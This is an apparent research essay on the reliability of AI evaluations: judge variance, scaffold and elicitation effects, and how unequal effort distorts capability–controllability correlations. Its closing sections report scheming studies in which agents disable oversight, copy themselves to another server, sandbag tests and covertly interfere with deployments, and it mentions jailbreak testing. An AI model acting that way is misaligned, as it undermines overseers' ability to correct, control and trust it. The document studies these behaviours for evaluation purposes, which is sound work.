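Messing applied generalizability theory to AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether responses are unsafe in any of 12 hazard categories. The data were 141 responses from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges each scored every response eight times with each of five wordings of the judge's instructions. The table gives the main sources of variance in the average score.

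| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Interaction of judge and item | 16.7% |
| Interaction of judge and wording | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

About 94% of the responses were safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about the borderline ones. The three sources that involve the judge account for 73% of the error. This figure stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out each judge in turn, so it doesn't depend on one unusual judge.

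In the safety data and a separate test on political texts, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53 to 70% too small, so the real ones were about two to three times as large. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would halve a test's standard error, at nine times the cost. Running all five wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

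More data can make the usual 95% interval more misleading. Messing had three language models judge several thousand matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. In a simulation, he then drew samples of these matches and estimated the average score from one judge with one wording. The interval should contain the average over all judges and wordings in 95% of trials, but with 2,000 matches it did so in only 78%, because it had narrowed around the result of one judge and wording.

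Three judges are very few for estimating how much judges vary. In Kishore's simulated data, three language models rate students' writing. The estimated variance in their strictness is 0.077, but its 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Messing's 43.8% describes the three judges Messing used well, but another three could give quite a different figure.

The 43.8% in Messing's analysis measures how much stricter some judges are than others overall. If the same judges score every model, that difference cancels in the rankings. The analysis has no term for the interaction between the tested model and the judge, so the 43.8% is not evidence that judges cause most of the error in rankings.

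*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports a similar case, comparing models of three sizes, each in a safety-trained version and a version modified to stop refusing. Among the three safety-trained models alone, the judge's effect was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tested model's effect was larger. The judge's effect looked relatively large because these models were much alike, and part of it was a difference in strictness that would cancel when models are compared.

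Messing estimated the interaction between model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, using 22,198 runs of 17 models under six scaffolds. The interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which becomes √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points, for the difference between two models. With a single scaffold, the interaction alone therefore adds a margin of nearly 10 points either way at 95% confidence. The leaderboard's published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but the intervals separated none once Messing included the scaffold interaction.

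That margin applies to a general claim that one model is better than another. A company that will only use one scaffold can treat that scaffold as fixed, which makes the interaction part of what it wants to measure. Judges can also be treated as fixed. In Kishore's simulated data, treating the three raters as the only ones of interest raises the reliability of one design from 0.93 to 0.98, but the scores then describe only what those three raters think.

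Developers can also exploit the noise. According to Messing, Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best result. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Messing projects that with about 3,500 votes per model, the randomness of human voting would raise the best score by 10 points on the site's rating scale. If a single judge model with one wording replaced the voters, the gain would be 41 points, and with three judges and five wordings it would be 7.

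### Why the share due to wording differs between studies

Wording accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance in the AILuminate data. Messing also cites *Brittlebench*, in which harmless changes to the prompt explained nearly half of the variance in performance. These figures are compatible because they describe different things.

The most important difference between the AILuminate analysis and *Brittlebench* is which prompt changed. In the AILuminate analysis, Messing kept the tested models' responses fixed and reworded only the judge's instructions, so the result does not show how the tested models would have reacted to a reworded request. *Brittlebench* changed the questions that the tested models had to answer.

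Which wordings an evaluator accepts can matter just as much. Messing also tested three models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Across four wordings, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording and its interactions made up 2.7% of the variance in the average. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it ran too long and got cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it didn't ask for the same answer format, which seems right, but another evaluator could easily have kept it.

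A source's share of the error also depends on how many items and wordings the test uses. In the earlier worked example, the effect of wording always has a standard deviation of 3 points, but it accounts for 90% of the variance with 400 items and one wording, 47% with 400 items and ten wordings, and about 2% (0.0009 out of 0.0409) with one item and one wording.

A factor can explain a small share of the variance and still have a large effect. In the scaffold study by Gringras, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in individual responses, although map-reduce lowered the average safety score by more than 7 points. Each response is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variance, 77.6%, is between responses to different items under the same conditions. To compare studies, a reader needs the variance components themselves or the effects in points, along with the number of items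 and wordings.

### A composite of four safety benchmarks

Gringras is one of the few to have calculated a reliability coefficient for safety scores with the model as the object of measurement. The coefficient is for the average score on his four benchmarks, which test stereotypes, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, across direct calls and three scaffolds. The calculation uses five models because he excluded Gemini 3 Pro, which had no valid sycophancy results.

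The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimated variance of the models' true scores was about 0.0007, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The coefficient implies an error variance about three times as large, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the estimate is right, the composite would rank two randomly chosen models correctly about two times in three.

The main reason is that the benchmarks rank the models differently. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the variance that Gringras included in the calculation. A model can be good at avoiding stereotypes and bad at resisting flattery, so this disagreement may not be a fault in any of the benchmarks. But it makes the composite ranking depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the reliability to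 only 0.51.

The interval is wide mostly because the study has only five models, too few to estimate how much models vary. Small changes to the analysis also change the estimate a lot. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini's incomplete results, and zero with the data from before Gringras removed invalid records. So the study doesn't establish that a composite safety score is unreliable, but it gives no good reason to rely on one. Low reliability also weakens any correlation between the composite and a capability score.

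### How much a single judge limits reliability

Automatic scoring works for multiple-choice questions, but most tests of compliance need a judge. If one judge happens to favour the style of certain models, adding items doesn't help, because the judge will favour those models on the new items too. In the formula for σ²(δ), the term σ²(mj)/J has no N in it. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, reliability can therefore rise no higher than

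σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mj))

Anand measured this ceiling using 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored answers from 0 to 5 for up to 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). One judge was deliberately weak, one was an old model, and one was a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. Anand therefore also calculated the ceilings using only the other six judges, all current models. The last two columns give the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items.

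| Benchmark | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed (from nine) | Judges needed (from six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |

Reliability depends heavily on the choice of judges, so a reliability figure means little unless the evaluator says which judges it covers. On MT-Bench, reliability with a single current judge can't exceed 0.798, just short of 0.8, however many questions the evaluator adds.

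Better scoring instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. Anand's general instructions asked only for an overall mark. When the judges instead used MT-Bench's instructions, with a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 on matched material.

In a smaller experiment with 11 systems and four judges, asking a judge which of two answers was better raised the single-judge ceiling further, to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for some systems the advantage was as large as 25 points. This uneven advantage can reorder models, so the evaluator has to present every pair in both orders.

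These benchmarks measure the quality of answers. Judging whether an email went out without approval depends less on personal taste, so the ceilings for compliance tests could be higher. But AILuminate's judges also choose between two verdicts, safe or unsafe, and they still disagreed about borderline refusals.

The choice of models also affects the ceiling. Anand's systems ranged from 2024 models to the current frontier. When he kept only ten current frontier models, the differences between systems fell to 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of his four question sets. A test that easily separates an old model from a new one may therefore be unable to rank the new ones.

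### Misreading a judge's reliability

Some evaluators check a judge by having it score the same responses several times. In Kishore's simulated data, agreement among five runs of the same rater with the same prompt is 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement. But the reliability of a single score is only 0.74 when differences among acceptable raters and prompts also count as error. Averaging the five runs raises it to 0.78, while averaging four scores from two raters with two prompts each raises it to 0.88.

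Agreement between runs can also be an artefact of the software. The service Anand used to query the judges stored their responses, and at first it returned exact copies for 99.8% of his repeat requests. If he had not checked the response identifiers, he would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

Other statistics depend more on the answers than on the judge. One is KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the points on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones. A judge without errors would also have received the coefficient of 0.52 mentioned earlier. In simulations for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a judge that was wrong about 4.7% of the time received coefficients from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. If all the answers are about equally good, even an excellent judge gets a low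 coefficient.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with slightly altered prompts, which reveals something about the judges themselves. But they also treat a reliability below 0.7 as grounds for rejecting a judge, writing that a low value suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that this value also depends on how much the scored samples differ.

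Comparing the judge's verdicts with known correct ones is more useful than calculating KR-20, which doesn't show how often the judge errs, in which direction, or on which checklist lines. In the checklist study, the real judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. An evaluator who knows this can expect the judge's scores to be too high and can rewrite the lines that cause most of the errors.

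Simple percentages of agreement need care as well, because judges can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure Gringras used to compare his two ways of scoring refusals, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call 94% of responses safe, about the rate in the AILuminate data, but pick those responses at random, they will agree on about 89% of all responses (0.94² + 0.06²). If two real judges with the same 94% rate agree on 90%, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.11. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges with the reference verdicts on MT-Bench and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with 85% of the verdicts but had a kappa of 0.51.

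Adding judges reduces the errors on which they differ, but not the errors they share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of trained human raters. The choice of model or prompt could account for only 15% of the error in predicting how much the pupils learned, and combining the models made the predictions worse. The size of the problem may differ when models check compliance, because that task is very different from rating lessons, and pupils' learning is hard for anyone to predict from a transcript.

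A shared bias can even raise the reliability coefficient. Kishore simulated ratings in which all the language models gave higher marks to longer answers. Because the models shared this bias, it was included in the coefficient as real variation in quality, and their combined ratings still correlated at 0.88 with those of the simulated human raters. The bias showed up only when Kishore checked whether the gap between the models' and the humans' marks grew with answer length.

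## How can unequal elicitation create, hide or reverse a correlation?

Random error in capability and controllability scores usually weakens the correlation between them. Unequal elicitation, where some models get more effort than others, can distort the correlation more, because the same effort may shift both of a model's scores.

### How effort comes to differ

The research organisation METR measures an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) spent two to three engineer-weeks per model on getting good results from OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the other models, they made at most minor changes to existing scaffolding.

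Most of the models ran in a basic loop similar to ReAct. But o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so the team gave it a more elaborate scaffold. At each step, o1 wrote a plan, proposed three commands using the plan and three without it, and rated each command twice. The scaffold then ran the command with the highest average rating.

That may have been a fair way to test o1, but part of the gap between o1 and the other models could come from the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues describe their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do. Lower bounds are less useful for comparing models, because one model's score may be close to its limit while another's is far below its own.

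An older example shows how large the difference can be. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models in a deliberately simple scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while the best public scaffold using the same model solved 62.2%. The leading scaffolds typically used more compute and often had separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again.

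The gap also depends on how much work people have put into a benchmark. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with a lot. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were 55% and 66%. They think the gap is smaller on Cybench because people had put far less work into it.

Starace points out that when each team tests its own model in its own best scaffold, differences in scores reflect the quality of both the models and the scaffolds. A researcher who collects scores from published papers often can't separate the two. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on, and 18.4% of full texts gave the test date.

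On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best one then available. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year. In the 746 papers that gave a test date and had a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the true gap may be much smaller.

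Old models can be tested well, but if academics with small budgets mostly test older models while developers and specialist evaluators test the newest ones, elicitation effort will rise with capability across the published scores. The audit didn't measure this pattern directly.

### What random error does to a correlation

Let G be a model's true capability and C its true controllability. The tests give

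g = G + u

c = C + v

where u and v are random errors that are unrelated to the true scores and to each other.

The covariance of two scores is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if models that are high on one score tend to be high on the other. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to +1.

Independent errors don't change the covariance, because they are as likely to push a pair of scores in the same direction as in opposite directions:

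Cov(g, c) = Cov(G, C)

But they do spread the scores out:

Var(g) = Var(G) + Var(u)

Var(c) = Var(C) + Var(v)

The observed correlation therefore has the same numerator as the true one and a larger denominator. The reliability of the capability score is R(g) = Var(G) / Var(g), and likewise for c. Substituting these gives a result that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R(g) × R(c))

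Suppose the true correlation between capability and controllability is −0.5. The capability score has a reliability of 0.9, and the controllability score has a reliability of 0.25, which is about the estimate for Gringras's composite of four safety benchmarks. Measurement error then shrinks the expected observed correlation to −0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.25), or about −0.24.

The weaker correlation is also much harder to detect. A researcher needs about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 136 for a correlation of −0.24.

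*A standard for test reliability in group research* explains that psychology researchers can make up for low reliability by adding participants. Evaluators can't easily add models, because only a few companies make leading ones. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one comparison with about 20 models, a correlation had to reach 0.62 to have an 80% chance of detection. With the reliabilities in the example, an average observed correlation of that size would require a true correlation of 1.3, which is impossible.

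Chance can also produce strong correlations in small samples. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### When the same effort shifts both scores

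Random error affects each score separately. To see what unequal effort does, let e be the elicitation effort that a model received, and ignore random error for the moment:

g = G + a·e

c = C + b·e

Here a is the amount that one unit of effort adds to the capability score, and b the amount it adds to the controllability score. Multiplying out the covariance gives four terms:

Cov(g, c) = Cov(G, C) + b·Cov(G, e) + a·Cov(C, e) + a·b·Var(e)

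Only the first term is the real relationship between capability and controllability. The second appears if evaluators give more effort to more capable models and that effort changes the controllability score. The third appears if effort is related to controllability and changes the capability score. The fourth remains even if evaluators assign effort at random, because extra effort shifts both scores of any model that happens to get it.

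The effort also changes the spread of the scores:

Var(g) = Var(G) + a²·Var(e) + 2a·Cov(G, e)

Var(c) = Var(C) + b²·Var(e) + 2b·Cov(C, e)

Suppose G, C and e each have a variance of 1, effort is unrelated to both traits, and a and b are both 0.6. Each observed score then has a variance of 1.36, and the correlation is

observed correlation = (true correlation + 0.36) / 1.36

If capability and controllability are unrelated, the researcher observes a correlation of 0.26. If the true correlation is −0.36, the observed correlation is zero, and if it is −0.2, the observed correlation is +0.12. If effort instead lowers the controllability score, so that b is −0.6, the 0.36 in the numerator becomes −0.36, and the observed correlation between unrelated traits is −0.26.

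Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derived the same kind of formula for biological measurements. A mistake in preparing a sample can affect every substance a laboratory measures in it, so two unrelated substances may seem to rise and fall together. Testing more samples doesn't remove the false correlation. Likewise, if the researcher in the example tested 136 AI models, they would only measure the false correlation of 0.26 more precisely.

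An effect of 0.6 standard deviations is plausible for capability. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the success rates of the 12 models from GPT-4 to o3 on HCAST, METR's main set of software tasks, have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so the effect would be about 9 points. On the harder GAIA questions, the choice of scaffold changed the scores of four of Starace's five models by more than 9 points. There is much less evidence about the size of b, and even its sign depends on what kind of work the evaluator does.

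### What determines the sign of b

Extra work usually raises a capability score, but it can push a controllability score up or down.

If the company with the email assistant keeps rewriting its approval rule until the assistant follows it, more effort raises the compliance rate. Effort spent training a model to follow instructions also raises the rate, while effort spent searching for requests that make the assistant break the rule lowers it.

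Safety teams often report the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer, because many comparisons involve unlike quantities or poor measurements. If one team searched for attacks for a month and another for a day, the first team's higher success rate may reflect the longer search.

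Effort meant for a capability test can also change a controllability score. In its guidelines for drawing out a model's full capabilities, ARC Evals (now METR) recommends at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, which should make a model more obedient. But it also tells evaluators to fix "spurious" failures, which don't reflect a real lack of ability. These include ethical refusals and waiting for confirmation or approval before continuing a task.

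This suits a capability test, but suppose the company trains its email assistant not to wait for approval and then uses the same modified assistant for the compliance test. The assistant will complete more tasks and probably send more messages without approval. The guidelines therefore contain some steps that make b positive and others that make it negative. (ARC Evals based them on experience and hadn't confirmed the categories experimentally.)

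A better scaffold can lower a safety score without changing the model's willingness to misbehave. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. A scaffold that helps the agent use its tools would raise its capability score. It would also lower the agent's AgentHarm safety score if the agent doesn't refuse the harmful tasks.

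A fixed budget can also make the errors in the two scores move in opposite directions. Saccenti and colleagues describe a similar case in chemistry, where software divides one signal between two overlapping substances, so overestimating one means underestimating the other. If an evaluator has 40 hours for each model, spending ten more on the capability test leaves ten fewer for improving the compliance prompts. Because more work on either test would raise its score, the capability score rises and the compliance score falls.

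### When newer models get more effort

So far, we have assumed that elicitation effort is unrelated to capability. In practice, developers may spend the most time on their newest models, and safety teams may attack those models hardest because they could do the most harm.

The next table shows the observed correlation for each of three true correlations. In the rows where more capable models get more effort, the correlation between effort and true capability is 0.5, and effort is related to controllability only through capability. As before, a is 0.6 and b is either 0.6 or −0.6.

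| Who gets more effort | What effort does to the controllability score | True correlation −0.36 | True correlation 0 | True correlation +0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to capability | Raises it | 0.00 | +0.26 | +0.53 |
| Unrelated to capability | Lowers it | −0.53 | −0.26 | 0.00 |
| More capable models | Raises it | +0.13 | +0.40 | +0.64 |
| More capable models | Lowers it | −0.64 | −0.40 | −0.13 |

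In the third row, more general models are harder to control, but their scores make them look easier to control. The last row shows the reverse error, where more general models are easier to control but look harder. Two groups could therefore test the same models and reach opposite conclusions if one spent its time tuning the newest models to obey and the other spent its time attacking them.

The error can also arise when every model gets the same capability test but safety teams search harder for failures in the more capable models. In that case, a is 0 and b is −0.6. With the same link between effort and capability, two unrelated traits would appear to have a correlation of −0.26.

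In this example, unequal effort distorts the correlation much less when it affects only the capability test than when it affects the controllability test. If b is 0 and more capable models get more effort on the capability test, a true correlation of −0.36 becomes −0.33. The extra effort mostly stretches the capability scale, because models that were already ahead move further ahead.

Effort can also go mainly to weaker models, as when an evaluator builds a special scaffold for a model that struggles with tools. Fixed compute budgets may also favor weaker models, since newer models can make good use of larger budgets than many benchmarks allow, as joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. If the correlation between effort and capability is −0.5 and effort raises both scores, two unrelated traits would show a correlation of 0.06, which is close to the true value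 of zero only because two errors happen to cancel.

### Why equal hours may not be enough

The derivation assumes that a unit of effort has the same effect on every model, but a change that helps one model can hurt another. Giving every model the same treatment may therefore still leave some closer to their best performance than others.

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Without solved examples in the prompt, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points. With two solved examples before each question, Qwen led by 16.6 points. Both models got the same examples. Each result is an average over 16 combinations of wording and answer order, so one unusual prompt can't explain the reversal.

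The layout of the examples caused Llama's poor result. When Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation, Llama's score no longer dropped. An evaluator who tried only the first format would have put equal effort into both models but underestimated only Llama.

In the formula, this means that a and b differ between models, which can create a false correlation even if e is the same for all of them. The correlation will be negative if the models that gain the most capability from a standard scaffold also lose the most compliance from it.

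### Ceiling effects

Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with a single published jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Eleven models refused every request and so tied at the test's maximum score, although some of them might have been much easier to break with a different prompt.

A ceiling on test scores weakens a correlation more when more models reach it. Suppose capability and controllability follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.5, and the test measures controllability perfectly up to its maximum score. If half of the models reach the maximum, the observed correlation is about −0.43. If 90% reach it, the correlation weakens to about −0.26 and depends on the few models that score below the maximum.

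Averaging scores over three jailbreak prompts left no model at the ceiling. After adjusting for the models' scores on two knowledge tests, the correlation between the averaged jailbreak score and AgentHarm safety was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the single prompt. Removing the ceiling probably explains part of that increase, but the extra prompts may also have measured something slightly different.

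Ceilings can also lead to unequal effort. An evaluator who finds that a model refuses everything may try harder attacks on that model alone. This separates models that tied at the top score, but it gives the models that refused everything a harder test than the rest. Their scores fall towards those of the other models, which hides part of the real difference.

A test's maximum score can make a false correlation look like a threshold. If developers tune each new model to pass a public compliance test, scores will rise with capability until they reach 100% and then stay flat. A researcher might conclude that controllability stops depending on capability beyond a certain point, when scores flattened only because they can't go above 100%.

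### Shared release dates and developers

Even if every model got equal elicitation, a correlation wouldn't show that generality makes systems easier or harder to control. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have newer safety training, so release date can take the place of effort in the formula and shift both measurements. Unlike effort, it shifts the traits themselves and not just the scores, so the correlation is real, but generality may not be its cause.

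A researcher could try to control for release date by comparing only the differences between models that the date doesn't explain, but few such differences remain. Pimpale and colleagues found that, for models that were the best available when they came out, a straight line through the release dates explained more than 91% of the variation in two measures of general capability.

That leaves less than 9% of the variation in capability scores to compare with controllability. If random error makes up 5% of the original variation (a reliability of 0.95), it makes up more than half of what remains, and the reliability falls to about 0.44. The problem is less severe in a sample that includes weaker models from each period, because the date explains less of the variation there.

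Differences between developers can be even more misleading, because they can reverse a correlation. Suppose developer A has three models with capability scores of 40, 50 and 60 and compliance rates of 70%, 65% and 60%. Developer B has three models with capability scores of 70, 80 and 90 and compliance rates of 90%, 85% and 80%. Within each developer, the more capable models are less compliant, with a correlation of −1. But across all six models the correlation is +0.63, because B's models are more capable and more compliant than A's.

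Wang and colleagues studied the correlation between capability and safety within companies, using a larger sample of 41 models from 12 developers. They measured capability with two knowledge tests. Among the six developers with at least four models each, the correlation was positive for some and negative for others. It averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks.

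Among models with similar capability scores, safety also varied by developer. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in safety ranks on the fictional scenarios and 57% on the jailbreak test. These estimates are rough because each developer contributed few models. Still, the figures suggest that several models from one company are not independent pieces of evidence, since those models may share training methods, system prompts or filters.

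The choice of developers can change a result as much as the choice of tests. Across 18 models, the correlation between two safety benchmarks was +0.02, but leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

Elicitation effort often differs between developers too. A company knows its own models well and can tune them for months before release, while an outside evaluator may have a few days. The developer then affects true capability, true controllability and the errors in both scores, and simply comparing scores can't separate these effects.

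### Why the usual correction fails

A researcher who knows both reliabilities can also use Spearman's formula to estimate the true correlation, by dividing the observed correlation by √(R(g) × R(c)). *Accounting for Experimental Noise* corrected for noise in this way and concluded that the amount of a gene's messenger RNA largely determines how much of its protein a yeast cell contains.

Even with purely random errors, the correction is unreliable in small samples. In the earlier example, it multiplies both the correlation and its uncertainty by about 2.1, turning −0.24 back into −0.5. With 29 models, the 95% interval would run from about −1.2 to +0.2, which includes zero and impossible values below −1. This interval assumes the researcher knows the reliabilities exactly. If they are estimates, the standard error must also include their uncertainty, as *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*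 explains.

In a simulation based on psychological tests of self-control, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* found that corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72 when the true correlation was 0.80, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Li and Ni got a similar result with real data when they compared two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn, using about 500 images in each of 100 categories. In 70 of the categories, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives a very large result.

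They then ran simulations with 50 units, a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2. The corrected estimate had an average squared error of 0.52, even after they cut off impossible values, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected one. With 500 units, a more cautious version of the correction reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.048. But in a comparison across systems, each unit is a whole model, and few such comparisons have even 50.

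Collecting more models would solve that problem, but it would not remove shared errors. Spearman's formula requires the errors in the two scores to be independent. When the same effort shifts both scores, the correction can move the estimate further from the truth. In the example with a and b at 0.6, unrelated traits have an observed correlation of 0.26. If the researcher correctly counts the effect of effort as error, each score has a reliability of 1/1.36, or about 0.74. Dividing the observed correlation by this reliability gives a corrected correlation of 0.36, although the true correlation is zero.

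The correction can't recover a hidden correlation either. A true correlation of −0.36 gave an observed correlation of 0, and dividing 0 by any reliability still gives 0.

A researcher might not notice the error. Researchers usually estimate reliability by repeating the test and checking how well the results agree. But a well-tuned scaffold helps a model every time, so the repeated scores agree and the benefit looks like real ability. The estimated reliability would then be close to 1, and the correction would leave the false correlation of 0.26 almost unchanged.

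In their own data, Li and Ni found that the errors in two measures of image difficulty had a correlation of 0.28 when both measures came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate, and one of 0.6 added 0.29. They avoided these shared errors by taking the two measures from different training runs.

An evaluator can do something similar by using separate runs, wordings and judges for the capability and controllability tests. This removes errors specific to one run or judge, but not the effect of weeks of staff work on a model, because every later run benefits from that work.

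For errors of that kind, Saccenti and colleagues give a different correction, which subtracts the part of the correlation that the shared error produces. In the example, that means subtracting a·b·Var(e), or 0.36, after correcting for the extra spread. To do this with real models, a researcher would need to know how much effort each model received and how that effort changed both scores. Most of the papers in the *Frontier Lag* audit didn't even give the test date.

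## What do published comparisons of capability and controllability show?

Researchers who have compared AI models on both capability and controllability disagree about how the two are related. Some found more unwanted behaviour in more capable models, while others found that larger models follow safety instructions at least as well as smaller ones. In the comparisons that covered the most models, the relationship depends on what the researchers measured.

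### More scheming in newer models

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) compares newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with an older model from each company. In each scenario, an agent receives a goal and then meets an obstacle to it, such as a plan to replace the agent. The agent can scheme by disabling its oversight, copying itself to another server or deliberately doing badly on a test.

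The scenarios had two main versions. One only stated the goal, while the other added a strong nudge, telling the agent to make sure it succeeded and that "nothing else matters". More capable models schemed more on average in both versions, but the results varied widely between tasks. Some newer models schemed significantly more than the older model on some tasks and significantly less on others.

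The nudge could have produced part of this rise. It gives a model that takes "nothing else matters" literally a reason to scheme, so better instruction following can look like worse controllability. Apollo Research also warns that its tests mix capability with propensity. If one model schemes in 70% of runs with the nudge and another in 30%, the first may be better at spotting the opportunity or more willing to take it. Only one task had a version with no goal, which Apollo considers its only clean measure of propensity.

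Apollo Research also had to do more work to test the newer models. In the original scenarios, the file that supposedly held another model's weights was implausibly small. Many of the newer models checked its size and identified the scenario as fake, so Apollo Research had to make the scenarios, including their dates, more believable. This probably made the comparison fairer, but it also adapted the test to the newest models.

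A comparison of two versions of Claude Opus 4 suggests that training after the main capabilities are in place can greatly affect how often a model schemes. Pooled over seven tasks, the released version schemed about half as often as an early one when neither was given the nudge, but there was no significant difference when both were. The two versions probably had similar capabilities, so capability is unlikely to explain the drop. An evaluator who tested only with the nudge would have missed the drop.

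Deliberate training can have an even larger effect. OpenAI and Apollo trained two models against covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Both drops were much larger than the gap between the two models before training. Mentions of being tested also became more frequent in both models' outputs after the training, which probably explains part of the improvement.

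Apollo Research's later results, listed by model in *Scheming research*, don't show scheming rising steadily with capability either. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower than the older o1 on the scheming tests. GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, but its successor, GPT-5.4, had low rates of sabotage and covert deception, comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. In July 2026, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

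These findings don't form a single series, because the tests changed from 14 tasks in 2024 to 26 evaluations for GPT-5. Some scheming may also go undetected because models recognize that they are being tested. Apollo found strong test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the highest rate of it so far in Meta's Muse Spark.

### What counts as scheming

The scoring can also change which models look worst. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes tests with a community version of Apollo's scenarios. The experimenters told each model either that it was being evaluated or that it was in real use, then subtracted the scheming rate in the "evaluation" runs from the rate in the "real use" runs. OpenAI's o1 had the largest difference in the project, at 40 percentage points.

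That difference came from a fault in the scoring program. Some scenarios started with an empty output file, and the program recorded a violation when the model had only read its instructions. Of the 712 runs affected, 676 were false positives, and o1's difference fell to zero after the correction. The fault was in the community version, so it doesn't show that Apollo's own scores were wrong.

A second problem was which behavior the scoring program counted. In one scenario, the model kept its own goal but learned that the company was about to deploy a harmful model alongside it. Claude Opus 4.6 secretly interfered in 12% of runs and openly objected in the other 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in about 92%. The two models are about 80 points apart if only secret interference counts, but score 100% and about 92% if any reaction counts.

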